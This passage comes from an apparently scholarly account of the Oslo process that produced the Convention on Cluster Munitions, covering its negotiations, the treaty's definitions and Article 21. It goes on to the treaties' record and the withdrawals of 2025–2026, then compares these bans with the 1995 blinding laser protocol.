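Most of the governments at the first Oslo conference were Western, but others joined as the meetings grew. In October 2007 Serbia hosted a separate meeting for countries where armies had used the weapon, and by Vienna more than 50 African states were taking part. These newcomers generally owned no cluster munitions and saw no reason to exempt any from a ban.

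About 15 governments, most of them military allies of the United States, began to coordinate against a total ban. They called themselves the "like-minded" and included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands. They wanted to keep some advanced weapons, to keep using banned ones during a transition period, and to protect joint operations with American forces. They thought that states that had never possessed cluster munitions did not understand them and had no real stake in the negotiation. Lebanon, which had no cluster munitions of its own but had a great many to clear from its territory, was among the most active states on the other side. Diplomats in the core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) nicknamed the supporters of a total ban the "teetotallers".

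The two camps clashed at Wellington. The like-minded wanted to negotiate their amendments immediately, but Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the meeting, insisted on leaving that to Dublin. He put their proposals in a separate compendium and sent the core group's draft forward as the basic text. The choice of text might have been decisive under Dublin's rules, because 15 states could not have blocked a two-thirds vote.

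Meanwhile the CCW had become active again. Canada had benefited in 1997 from blocked talks in the rival forum, but in June 2007 the United States announced that it would now support negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW, without saying what result it wanted. That November the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal". The CCW talks gave reluctant governments an alternative to Oslo, and some of the like-minded states hoped to use it. But by early 2008 the CCW's experts had produced a one-page working definition with 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible readings.

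### Defining a cluster munition

Negotiators in the Oslo process could define the banned weapons in two ways. They could sort cluster munitions into good and bad types and ban the bad ones, as the CCW's experts had long been trying to do. Or they could ban every munition that scatters explosive submunitions and then let governments argue for exceptions. Both methods could in theory produce the same list, but a general ban puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a weapon, so the weapon stays banned if the evidence is unclear.

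Even campaigners disagreed at first about which cluster munitions to ban. At the start of 2007 Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to call for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, because they thought governments would find that easier to support. Others in the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign's umbrella group, thought such a call would lead back to the CCW's technical debates. By October the coalition was lobbying the core group for a general ban with exceptions.

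Article 1 of the text that Austria circulated before the Vienna conference prohibited cluster munitions outright. Article 2 defined them as munitions designed to release explosive submunitions, then left space for three exclusions, marked (a), (b) and (c), with only three dots after each letter. A government that wanted an exclusion had to persuade the others to add it.

States agreed easily to exempt munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar). Their main dispute was over reliability. Germany had proposed in the CCW that a cluster munition should count as reliable if no more than 1 percent of its submunitions failed. Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland argued that self-destruct mechanisms made submunitions such as the M-85 acceptable.

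At Vienna, three specialists presented a study of the M-85 submunition. Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which was clearing land in Lebanon, and Ove Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment. Colin King, a former British soldier, was an independent explosives expert. They compared Norwegian test results with what clearance teams had found in southern Lebanon. About 10 percent of M-85s with the self-destruct mechanism had failed in combat, compared with a supposed rate of 1 percent.

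The study may have overestimated the average failure rate, because the UN had assigned the clearance teams to places where it already knew there were unexploded M-85s, and the sample may have missed strikes that left few duds. But the true average would have had to be far below 10 percent for the 1 percent claim to hold, and even 1 percent leaves many duds when an army fires in the quantities that Israel did. The involvement of a defence laboratory also made it hard to dismiss the study as campaign material.

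The study did not persuade every government, but it ended any realistic chance of an exemption based on failure rates. Several of the like-minded states had also quoted the ICRC's phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" as a standard that good cluster munitions could meet. At the same conference, the ICRC's delegation replied that the phrase described almost all existing cluster munitions and was never meant as a test for exemptions.

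At Dublin, MacKay took charge of the definition again. Governments proposed exceptions based on the number of submunitions, self-destruction, sensors or "direct fire" at a visible target. MacKay questioned them on the humanitarian effects of each, and King was there to give technical assessments. The UN, the ICRC and campaigners were also present. Borrie writes that most of the proposed criteria were pretexts for states to keep particular weapons they already owned.

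In the final treaty a cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Munitions for air defence or for producing electronic effects fall outside the definition, as do those that release only flares, smoke or chaff. Landmines are also outside, because other treaties cover them. A further exception, paragraph 2(c), applies to any munition that meets all five of these conditions:

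| Feature | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Fewer than ten submunitions | Limits the area affected and the number of possible duds |
| Weight | Each weighs more than 4 kg | Keeps small bomblets inside the ban |
| Target detection | Each detects and engages a single target | Prevents the saturation of a whole area |
| Self-destruction | Each has an electronic mechanism | Destroys a submunition that finds no target |
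| Self-deactivation | Each loses power automatically, for instance when a battery runs down | Disables a submunition if self-destruction fails |

A weapon that fails any one of the conditions is illegal. The French Ogre had a self-destruct mechanism, but its 63 submunitions of 244 grams each were too many and too light. France withdrew it from service when it signed the convention. The M-85 is also far too light, and its self-destruct mechanism is mechanical rather than electronic. Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions use sensors to find individual vehicles, meet all the conditions and remain legal.

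Norway had proposed the weight rule, with support from France and the Cluster Munition Coalition. The coalition's negotiators tried to make the exception as narrow as possible, though some of its campaigners at first accused them of conceding too much. Supporters of a total ban opposed any exception in principle. Their objection has some force, since paragraph 2(c) specifies how a weapon must be built but not how often it may fail, and the M-85 had just shown how far a weapon's performance can fall short of its design. The exception also favours countries rich enough to buy sensors. But without the exception, Germany, France and Sweden would have had to give up the weapons they were counting on as replacements.

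### Fighting beside an ally that still uses them

Joint operations were the last major problem. American officials had warned their allies that the treaty would hinder military cooperation. One of them, Stephen Mull, told reporters during the Dublin conference that American warships could not join relief operations with treaty members, because most US military units carried cluster munitions. Even delegates from NATO countries found this hard to take seriously, but they did face a legal problem. The treaty forbids members to assist anyone in a banned activity, and a Canadian or British officer working in an American-led headquarters might give such assistance without ever handling a cluster bomb.

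A Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener, negotiated on this point with fewer than 20 delegations, mostly in private. The result was Article 21, whose third paragraph allows members and their soldiers to take part in military operations with non-members that might do things the treaty prohibits. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. The article also requires members to inform their allies of their obligations under the treaty and make their best efforts to discourage those allies from using cluster munitions.

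Britain also asked for an explicit right to host non-members that stored cluster munitions on British territory. It was legally responsible for the American bases there, including the one on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the United States probably stored cluster munitions at some of them. Italy and several countries in central and eastern Europe had similar worries. Most other delegations saw such a right as a loophole, and the final text does not mention hosting.

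Campaigners were still unhappy with Article 21. A member's troops might come under fire and call for American air support. If the Americans choose the weapon, the troops have not broken the fourth paragraph, even if they could guess it would be a cluster bomb. It is also unclear whether the article overrides the ban on assistance in Article 1, because the permission for joint operations begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1". A government could conclude that its soldiers may help with a cluster strike as long as they don't carry it out or ask for it. On the stricter reading, the article protects soldiers who merely serve in the same operation, while deliberate help remains illegal. On the last full day of negotiations, the Cluster Munition Coalition asked for wording that would have confirmed the ban on assistance, but Canada refused to reopen the text.

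Supporters of Article 21 could say that several NATO members would not have joined without it. This is likely but not certain, because most NATO members had already joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no comparable article. Article 21 does little to weaken the ban as long as non-members leave their cluster munitions in storage. Its effect became a more pressing question in July 2023, when the United States announced that it would send cluster shells to Ukraine, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) reports.

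### Britain changes sides

For most of this period Britain worked to limit or delay a ban. In 2006 its diplomats argued that existing law was adequate, and they were annoyed when Norway's announcement overshadowed the mandate they had just brokered. But ministers disagreed. Hilary Benn, the development minister, had questioned the use of cluster munitions in a letter to cabinet colleagues that reached *The Times* on the eve of the review conference. In February 2007 Benn helped persuade the foreign and defence ministries to endorse the Oslo Declaration.

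Britain came to Dublin hoping to keep two weapons, the M-85 and the M73. The Vienna study had left little chance of saving the M-85, but British negotiators fought hard for the M73, a submunition for rockets fired from Apache helicopters. On 19 May, the day the conference opened, several retired generals wrote to *The Times* urging the government to give up all its cluster munitions. British newspapers and broadcasters followed the talks closely, and campaigners had good contacts in the press and parliament. On 21 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, told the defence ministry to reassess the remaining stocks.

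On the evening of 27 May, *The Guardian* reported that Britain was preparing to scrap its entire arsenal of cluster munitions. That same evening, British negotiators accepted Article 21 without the right to host. Brown confirmed the next day that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, compares the landmine and cluster munition treaties and concludes that both set off rapid norm cascades, the accelerating adoption that Finnemore and Sikkink described, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. Campaigners usually "name and shame" governments that lag behind, but they can also publicly praise those that move first.

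The British government faced embarrassing coverage at home as long as it defended the M73. Brown then presented the reversal as a contribution to "as strong a Convention as possible". When the conference met to consider the final text, Zambia, speaking for the African states, commended the announcement. The praise also helped the organisers, because many African delegations had wanted a total ban and were now deciding whether to accept a compromise.

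Reputation was probably not the only reason Britain changed its position. By 27 May the core group knew that it could finish the treaty without Britain, although its chairman feared that other US allies might then stay out too. British negotiators could no longer expect to save their weapons by holding out, and they already had most of what they needed on joint operations. The British government was also open to pressure. Its ministers were divided, the press was paying attention, and the government had spent fifteen months in a process whose aim it had endorsed. Campaigners had much less leverage over the United States, which never took part and so had endorsed no declaration that anyone could hold it to.

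Dáithí Ó Ceallaigh, the Irish diplomat who presided at Dublin, issued a complete text on 28 May and refused to let delegations renegotiate it. It contained the sensor exception and Article 21, which the like-minded states needed, but no transition period. Zambia warned that the African states would reconsider if anyone reopened the text. Ó Ceallaigh made one change because Lebanon would not agree without it, adding the word "strongly" to the passage encouraging past users to help clear their unexploded submunitions. Delegates formally adopted the treaty two days later.

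### Differences from the landmine campaign

Cluster munitions had more defenders than anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Finland and Japan seemed determined to keep most of their stocks, and even Sweden and Switzerland, early supporters of new rules, drifted away from the core group partly because they wanted to keep theirs. The sceptics' theory that states ban only weapons they can spare explains some of the outcome. Germany had already decided in 2006 to buy no more traditional cluster munitions, and the weapons it planned to buy instead remained legal. The theory explains less about Britain, which was still defending the M73 in the last week of the talks.

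The campaigners of 2007 also had an advantage over their predecessors because they had seen the method work. Many of them, like many of the diplomats, had taken part in the Ottawa process. In December 2006 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines added cluster munitions to its work, with Norwegian funding.

The Cluster Munition Coalition relied less on mass protest than the landmine campaign had, and more on the press and on lobbying particular decision-makers. Some British organisations had lost faith in mass protest after a million people marched in London in 2003 without stopping the invasion of Iraq, and the deadline at the end of 2008 left little time to organise it. The coalition also brought survivors to the conferences, including Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American submunition. Some members worried about exploiting the victims,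 so Handicap International gave survivors medical and psychological support and a say in what they did.

The United States also changed its approach. After leaving the 1997 landmine negotiations with nothing, it stayed out of the cluster munitions talks. It had no intention of signing the treaty, but it pressed its concerns on its allies in private. The allies did not get everything it might have wanted, but they secured protection in Article 21 for joint operations with American forces.

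## What the two treaties changed, and the withdrawals since 2025

Most members of the two treaties have kept their promises, and some states that never joined also changed their conduct, at least for a time. But Russia and Ukraine have used both weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Since March 2025, five countries, all bordering Russia, have left one treaty or both.

Most of the evidence comes from two annual reports, *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*. ICBL-CMC, formed in 2011 when the two campaign coalitions merged, publishes them. It advocates for both bans, but nobody else tracks casualties, stocks and producers on this scale.

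### What the members did

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| States at signing | 122 | 94 |
| Parties in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions with 179 million submunitions |
| Members that have finished clearing their land | 31 by late 2025 | 18 of the 28 that reported contamination |
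| Producers outside the treaty | About a dozen; more than 50 countries once made mines | 18, including states that only reserve the right to produce |
| Casualties recorded in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

Members have done best at destroying their stocks. All 41 members of the cluster munition treaty that had stocks to destroy have finished, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026). Peru and South Africa were the last, in 2024. This is also the part of the treaties that a new government cannot easily undo, because its army would have to buy or build the weapons again.

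Clearance is slower and depends on donors. In 2025 teams cleared 163 square kilometres of mined land, less than the year before, and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a British clearance charity. At least 65 states and other areas probably still have mines in the ground. Teams cleared a record area of cluster munition remnants in 2025, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), even though the United States froze its foreign aid that February. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) describes disrupted work in Southeast Asia, and reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan after Washington ended some grants altogether.

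Casualty figures are weaker evidence of the treaties' effect than they seem. The mid-1990s estimate of 2,000 mine victims a month implies about 24,000 a year, whereas *Landmine Monitor* recorded some 3,300 in 2013, its lowest total. Because the earlier figure is an estimate and the later one counts known incidents, the size of the real fall is uncertain. The count has since doubled. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria for 2025, together about half the world total. Neither country is a member, and armed groups that cannot sign treaties lay many of the mines.

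Cluster munition casualties rise and fall with the wars even more closely. The Monitor recorded 149 in 2021, 1,172 in 2022 and a little over 300 in 2024. Of the 1,063 in 2025, at least 927 were in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of that year's casualties. Unexploded submunitions, which had been central to the case for the ban, caused only 117.

Confirmed violations are rare. ICBL-CMC's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reported no use by any member since governments adopted the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. Mali may be the first exception. Mine Action Review, a research project on clearance, is calling for an investigation into allegations that cluster munitions were used there, possibly supplied by Africa Corps, a Russian force fighting alongside the Malian army. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, Ukraine is the most serious case. Unidentified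 people have also laid new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members.

The members' good record does not prove that the treaties caused it. States that expected to need a weapon mostly stayed out, so those that joined were always the most likely to comply. But 41 governments destroyed the cluster munitions they had, including Britain, which had fought to keep some of its own.

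### Bower on states that never joined

Campaigners also make the larger claim that a ban restrains states that haven't joined it. The political scientist Adam Bower defends this claim in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), arguing that a treaty can change the standard by which governments judge one another, including those that reject the treaty. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty meet regularly, exchange reports and discuss what non-members do. A non-member may then find it easier to comply in part, or to justify its exceptions, than to dismiss the norm.

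Much of the record up to 2022 fits. Many non-members stopped producing or exporting mines, some attended the treaty's meetings as observers, and few used mines openly. The United States is the best test, because it had the means to ignore the treaty and has changed its policy with almost every president:

| Administration | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| Clinton, 1998 | Join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
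| G. W. Bush, 2004 | Drop the goal of joining; give up mines without self-destruct mechanisms after 2010; keep the others indefinitely |
| Obama, 2014 | End production; no use outside Korea |
| Trump, 2020 | Allow commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| Biden, 2022 | Return to the Obama policy |
| Biden, 2024 | Send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| Trump, 2025 | Remove the geographical limits, according to *The Washington Post* |

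American conduct changed much less than American policy did. After the 1991 Gulf War, and until at least 2024, the only recorded American use of anti-personnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Even the Bush administration gave up the long-lasting mines that had done the most harm to civilians. Both facts support Bower's argument.

But the United States spent most of those years fighting insurgents and much weaker armies, and had no long front to defend, so its restraint sacrificed little military advantage. American policy also reversed twice between 2014 and 2022 while the treaty and its membership barely changed, which is hard to explain with Bower's theory. International disapproval may have mattered mainly because it gave one American party an argument against the other.

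The open trade in mines almost disappeared, but the timing suggests that something other than the treaty caused the decline. Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan had all announced limits of some kind by the end of 1997. The campaign and the talks in the CCW may have led to these restrictions. The treaty probably kept the trade from reviving, because more than 160 countries could no longer legally buy mines. Losing most of their customers would have constrained even exporters who felt no shame about selling them.

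### When outsiders needed the weapons

On the rival reading, states outside the treaties gave up only what they could spare, and went back to these weapons once they had a use for them. The war in Ukraine is the main evidence. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively. Ukraine never joined the cluster munition treaty and has used cluster munitions too, but it is bound by the Mine Ban Treaty. At a briefing on the 2025 *Landmine Monitor* (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025), researchers reported that the two sides had used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine since February 2022. They had also found photographs, posted by Russian forces, of mines delivered by drone.

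The Biden administration agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells in July 2023 because Ukraine was running out of ordinary ones and the United States had large stocks. American law barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, and the Pentagon put the rate for these shells at up to 2.35 percent, so Biden used a waiver. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) counted at least seven transfers to Ukraine up to October 2024.

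Bower's supporters can point to how the United States handled this. Biden called the decision difficult and presented it as a stopgap, and Ukraine promised in writing to keep the shells out of cities and to record where it fired them. Governments do not usually give such assurances about ordinary ammunition. But the stigma affected how the United States explained the decision, and the conditions attached to it, much more than the decision itself. Several allies, including Britain and Canada, restated their opposition but imposed no real consequences on the United States. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as Germany's foreign minister, said as president that Germany could not stand in America's way.

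In November 2024 Biden also approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, the first known American export of them since 1992. The news came during the Mine Ban Treaty's five-yearly review conference in Cambodia, where survivors protested (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). The earlier cluster munition transfers were between two countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire mines.

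Trade and production have picked up elsewhere. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Submunitions made in North Korea turned up in Ukraine in 2025. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations that Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran in 2026. The Monitor could not verify these allegations.

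Thailand's case is a particular problem for measuring the norm by diplomatic support. Thailand regularly voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty without joining it, as China still does. In 2025 it acknowledged firing cluster munitions at Cambodia. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) quotes a Cambodian official's figure of 6 to 7 million submunitions, though this figure comes from only one side in the conflict.

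Support at the UN has weakened a little as well. Between 144 and 148 states voted for the cluster munition resolution each year from 2021 to 2023, compared with 121 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the equivalent resolution on landmines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024).

Bower seems right that states outside the Ottawa treaty treated mines as a weapon they had to justify using. This was enough to restrain a state that had little use for them. But no government fighting a major war for territory appears to have refrained from using mines or cluster munitions because of a treaty it had not joined.

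### The withdrawals

No state had ever left a treaty banning a whole class of weapon on humanitarian grounds until Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. The exits from the Mine Ban Treaty followed within a year:

| State | Treaty | Joined | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
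| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had no cluster munitions. Its defence officials argued that a country preparing to resist an invasion should not announce in advance which weapons it would refuse to use, least of all when Russia was using them. Its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had all stayed out of the cluster munition treaty. At the 2015 review conference, Lithuania had already joined Britain, Australia and Canada in expressing reservations about condemning "any use" by any actor, according to Human Rights Watch's *Nations condemn cluster munition attacks* (2015). *Preventing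 human suffering from cluster bombs*, by the British campaign group Article 36, dismissed their position as "bizarre and isolated legal contortions".

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom of choice. Two weeks later Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced that it also planned to leave. It had destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty.

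The governments had different reasons for withdrawing. Estonia said it had no current plans to acquire or use mines and presented its exit largely as solidarity with its allies. Latvia wanted its army to have more freedom to act in a crisis. Poland was fortifying its eastern border. Poland, Finland and Lithuania have all since discussed making mines again.

All of these exits were legal, because the treaties let a member leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. Critics object that the members had promised "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, and that a humanitarian rule for wartime is worth little if governments drop it when war looks likely. Members of the cluster munition treaty expressed "deep regret" at Lithuania's decision and feared that it would set a precedent. The Baltic and Finnish decisions on mines suggest they were right, although these governments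 faced the same threat as Lithuania and might have left anyway.

The five are still bound by the general law of armed conflict and by the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, which requires armies to record and mark minefields and to limit how long scattered mines stay live. The protocol's weakness led Canada to start the Ottawa process.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025. Military analysts said withdrawing could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But in July, Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

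The treaty has no provision for suspension, and ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls Ukraine's attempt to suspend it unlawful. Ukraine's best argument comes from the general law of treaties, which in narrow cases lets a state suspend an agreement after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. But the legal case against Ukraine is strong, because the states that negotiated a treaty about a weapon of war plainly foresaw war, and they wrote Article 20 to stop members from escaping their obligations during one.

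The moral case is less clear. Ukraine gave up its right to use mines and was then invaded by a much larger state that had kept that right. Supporters of the ban reply that Ukrainian civilians will have to live with the mines no matter who laid them. In practice, no member can force Ukraine to comply, and few want to punish it while it is under attack.

### The position in December 2026

The withdrawals have not so far led to a wider exit. The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members in late 2025. Five then left and Lebanon joined, which leaves the 162 reported in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The cluster munition treaty has 112 members after Vanuatu joined in 2025, but only three states have joined since the previous review conference ended in 2021.

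Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions met for its third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed a five-year plan and condemned any use of the weapons by any party. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) mainly describes the plan's new environmental commitments. A draft of the plan from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) called for "a proactive and principled response" to the withdrawal and to new transfers and use. Cambodia, which had been hit by cluster munitions in 2025, condemned them at the conference but still had not joined the convention.

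### Facing an army outside the ban

Norway is now the only one of the six NATO countries with a land border with Russia that still belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that the stigma against mines would weaken if committed states began to leave. Norway's border is short and remote, so it has less use for mines than Finland does. Norway also led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would hurt its reputation more. Finland and Poland joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012, when most of Europe had been in it for years and Russia seemed less dangerous. If they joined partly to be respectable, as Finnemore and Sikkink's model suggests, that motive may not outweigh a serious threat.

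Russia's refusal to join the Ottawa treaty matters less directly than it seems. Finland wants mines because they might slow Russian infantry, so its generals could have made the same request even if Russia had signed but kept its army and its intentions. In this respect the two bans differ from agreements in which each side gives up a weapon on condition that the other does. Their members promised to abstain whatever their enemies did. That is why the treaties could go ahead without the great powers, but it also means that a member gets little protection in return.

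The stability of such a ban therefore depends heavily on whether its members think they can defend themselves without the weapon. In the 1990s the ICRC's military study helped persuade them that they could. The war in Ukraine made many officers reconsider, especially after dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Anti-tank mines, artillery and drones did much to stop it, so the battle does not settle how useful anti-personnel mines are. But a government preparing to defend against an invasion may not wait for better evidence. Article 20 gives it another reason to hurry, because leaving takes six months in peacetime and is not possible once a member has been attacked.

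## Two other bans: blinding lasers in 1995 and nuclear weapons in 2017

The landmine and cluster munition bans both covered weapons in wide use, and both came about outside the consensus forum and without the great powers. Because the cases are so alike, it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered. Two other treaties help show which did. In 1995 CCW members banned blinding lasers by consensus, with the great powers taking part, before any army had deployed the weapons widely. In 2017 a majority of states voted to adopt a ban on nuclear weapons, against the wishes of most governments that own them. These two treaties are only loose controls, since the weapons differ in many other ways.

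### Four meetings of experts

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide munitions and communicate. A strong beam can also destroy an optical sensor or a human retina. It is silent and needs power but no ammunition. Rosert and Sauer write that militaries in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers in the decades after the mid-1960s.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a few states that were interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, took part in the later negotiations and supported a ban.

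The ICRC began to follow the specialist military press, which suggested that armies really were developing lasers to blind people. It then called four meetings:

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Military and laser experts, eye doctors, psychologists, lawyers | Whether armies would acquire such weapons in quantity, and whether the law already forbade them |
| May–June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye | Technical and medical effects |
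| November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons, psychiatrists | How blindness compares with other war injuries |
| April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries, six of the scientists | Whether to regulate the weapons by treaty |

The ICRC held the third meeting because opponents of a treaty argued that it was better for a soldier to lose his sight than his life. Supporters of a ban replied that laser blindness is sudden and permanent, that no surgery or prosthesis can relieve it, and that many victims would become severely depressed. The opponents' argument also works only if the laser replaces a bullet, but an army with both could blind some soldiers and shoot others.

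At the last meeting the experts disagreed on whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but the vast majority wanted a new CCW protocol. Governments were harder to convince. Campaigners against mines could point to farmers and children who had lost limbs, but a laser hits the person a soldier aims it at and does not kill. Many officials accepted that armies must spare civilians but doubted that the law should limit the injuries armies inflict on enemy soldiers in combat. Rosert and Sauer call the eventual protocol the only contemporary weapons ban based on the principle of unnecessary suffering.

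### The American reversal

The 1995 review conference was meant to deal with landmines. Lasers got onto its agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for a chance to discuss new protocols. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having any such protocol, but its objection alone could have blocked it. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers had concluded that even intentional blinding was legal.

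By then the ICRC had moved from expert reports to a public appeal. In September 1994 it published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people joined its call for a ban.

Two weapons that were almost ready for sale then made the danger harder to dismiss. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers could mount on a rifle. The manufacturer described it as a device for detecting and jamming optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

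In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American laser weapon programmes. Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage and further contacts with the ICRC prompted the Pentagon to review both the weapons and its opposition to a protocol. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations.

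Political pressure was probably not the only reason. At a briefing that October, Pentagon officials spoke of a chance to stop the proliferation of a dangerous new weapon. Blinding lasers were small enough to spread quickly, and American soldiers would have been among the targets, so a ban that other armies also observed would protect them. In this respect the laser ban resembled traditional arms control, in which each side benefits from the other's restraint.

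### What the protocol bans and what it leaves legal

According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the members completed only the laser protocol in Vienna, not the stronger rules on mines. The laser negotiations took four half-day sessions. China had never said whether it would support a protocol, but its delegate agreed to negotiate at the first session.

France and Germany wanted to outlaw the act of deliberate blinding. The United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons built for that purpose, because they feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face a war crimes charge. The German delegation replied that the conference should be concerned about the victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals. On 3 October a few of the states most concerned worked out a compromise and presented it to the others as the only one possible.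 Its definition of the banned weapon largely followed Perry's announcement. Fifteen states said they would have preferred stricter rules.

| Article | Rule | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind the unaided eye permanently | Producing and stockpiling them |
| 2 | All feasible precautions against permanent blindness when using other lasers | Rangefinders and target designators |
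| 3 | The ban does not cover incidental blinding during legitimate use | Lasers for use against optical equipment |
| 4 | "Permanent blindness" means an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight | Lasers that dazzle temporarily |

The ICRC won one significant improvement to Article 1. The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, but the French thought it covered only weapons with no other function. At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote the American interpretation into the text. As a result, a manufacturer can't make a blinding weapon legal by giving it a second use.

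Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria secured the ban on transfers, arguing that a member might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol. Austria also proposed that members consult each other about compliance, but the proposal lapsed, mainly for lack of time.

Some permitted uses come close to the prohibited one. A laser that dazzles people at one distance will blind them at a shorter one. A beam aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore illegal, although Article 3 exempts lasers used against "optical equipment" without distinguishing binoculars from electronic sensors.

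### How much governments gave up

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since the 1868 prohibition of exploding bullets to outlaw a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield.

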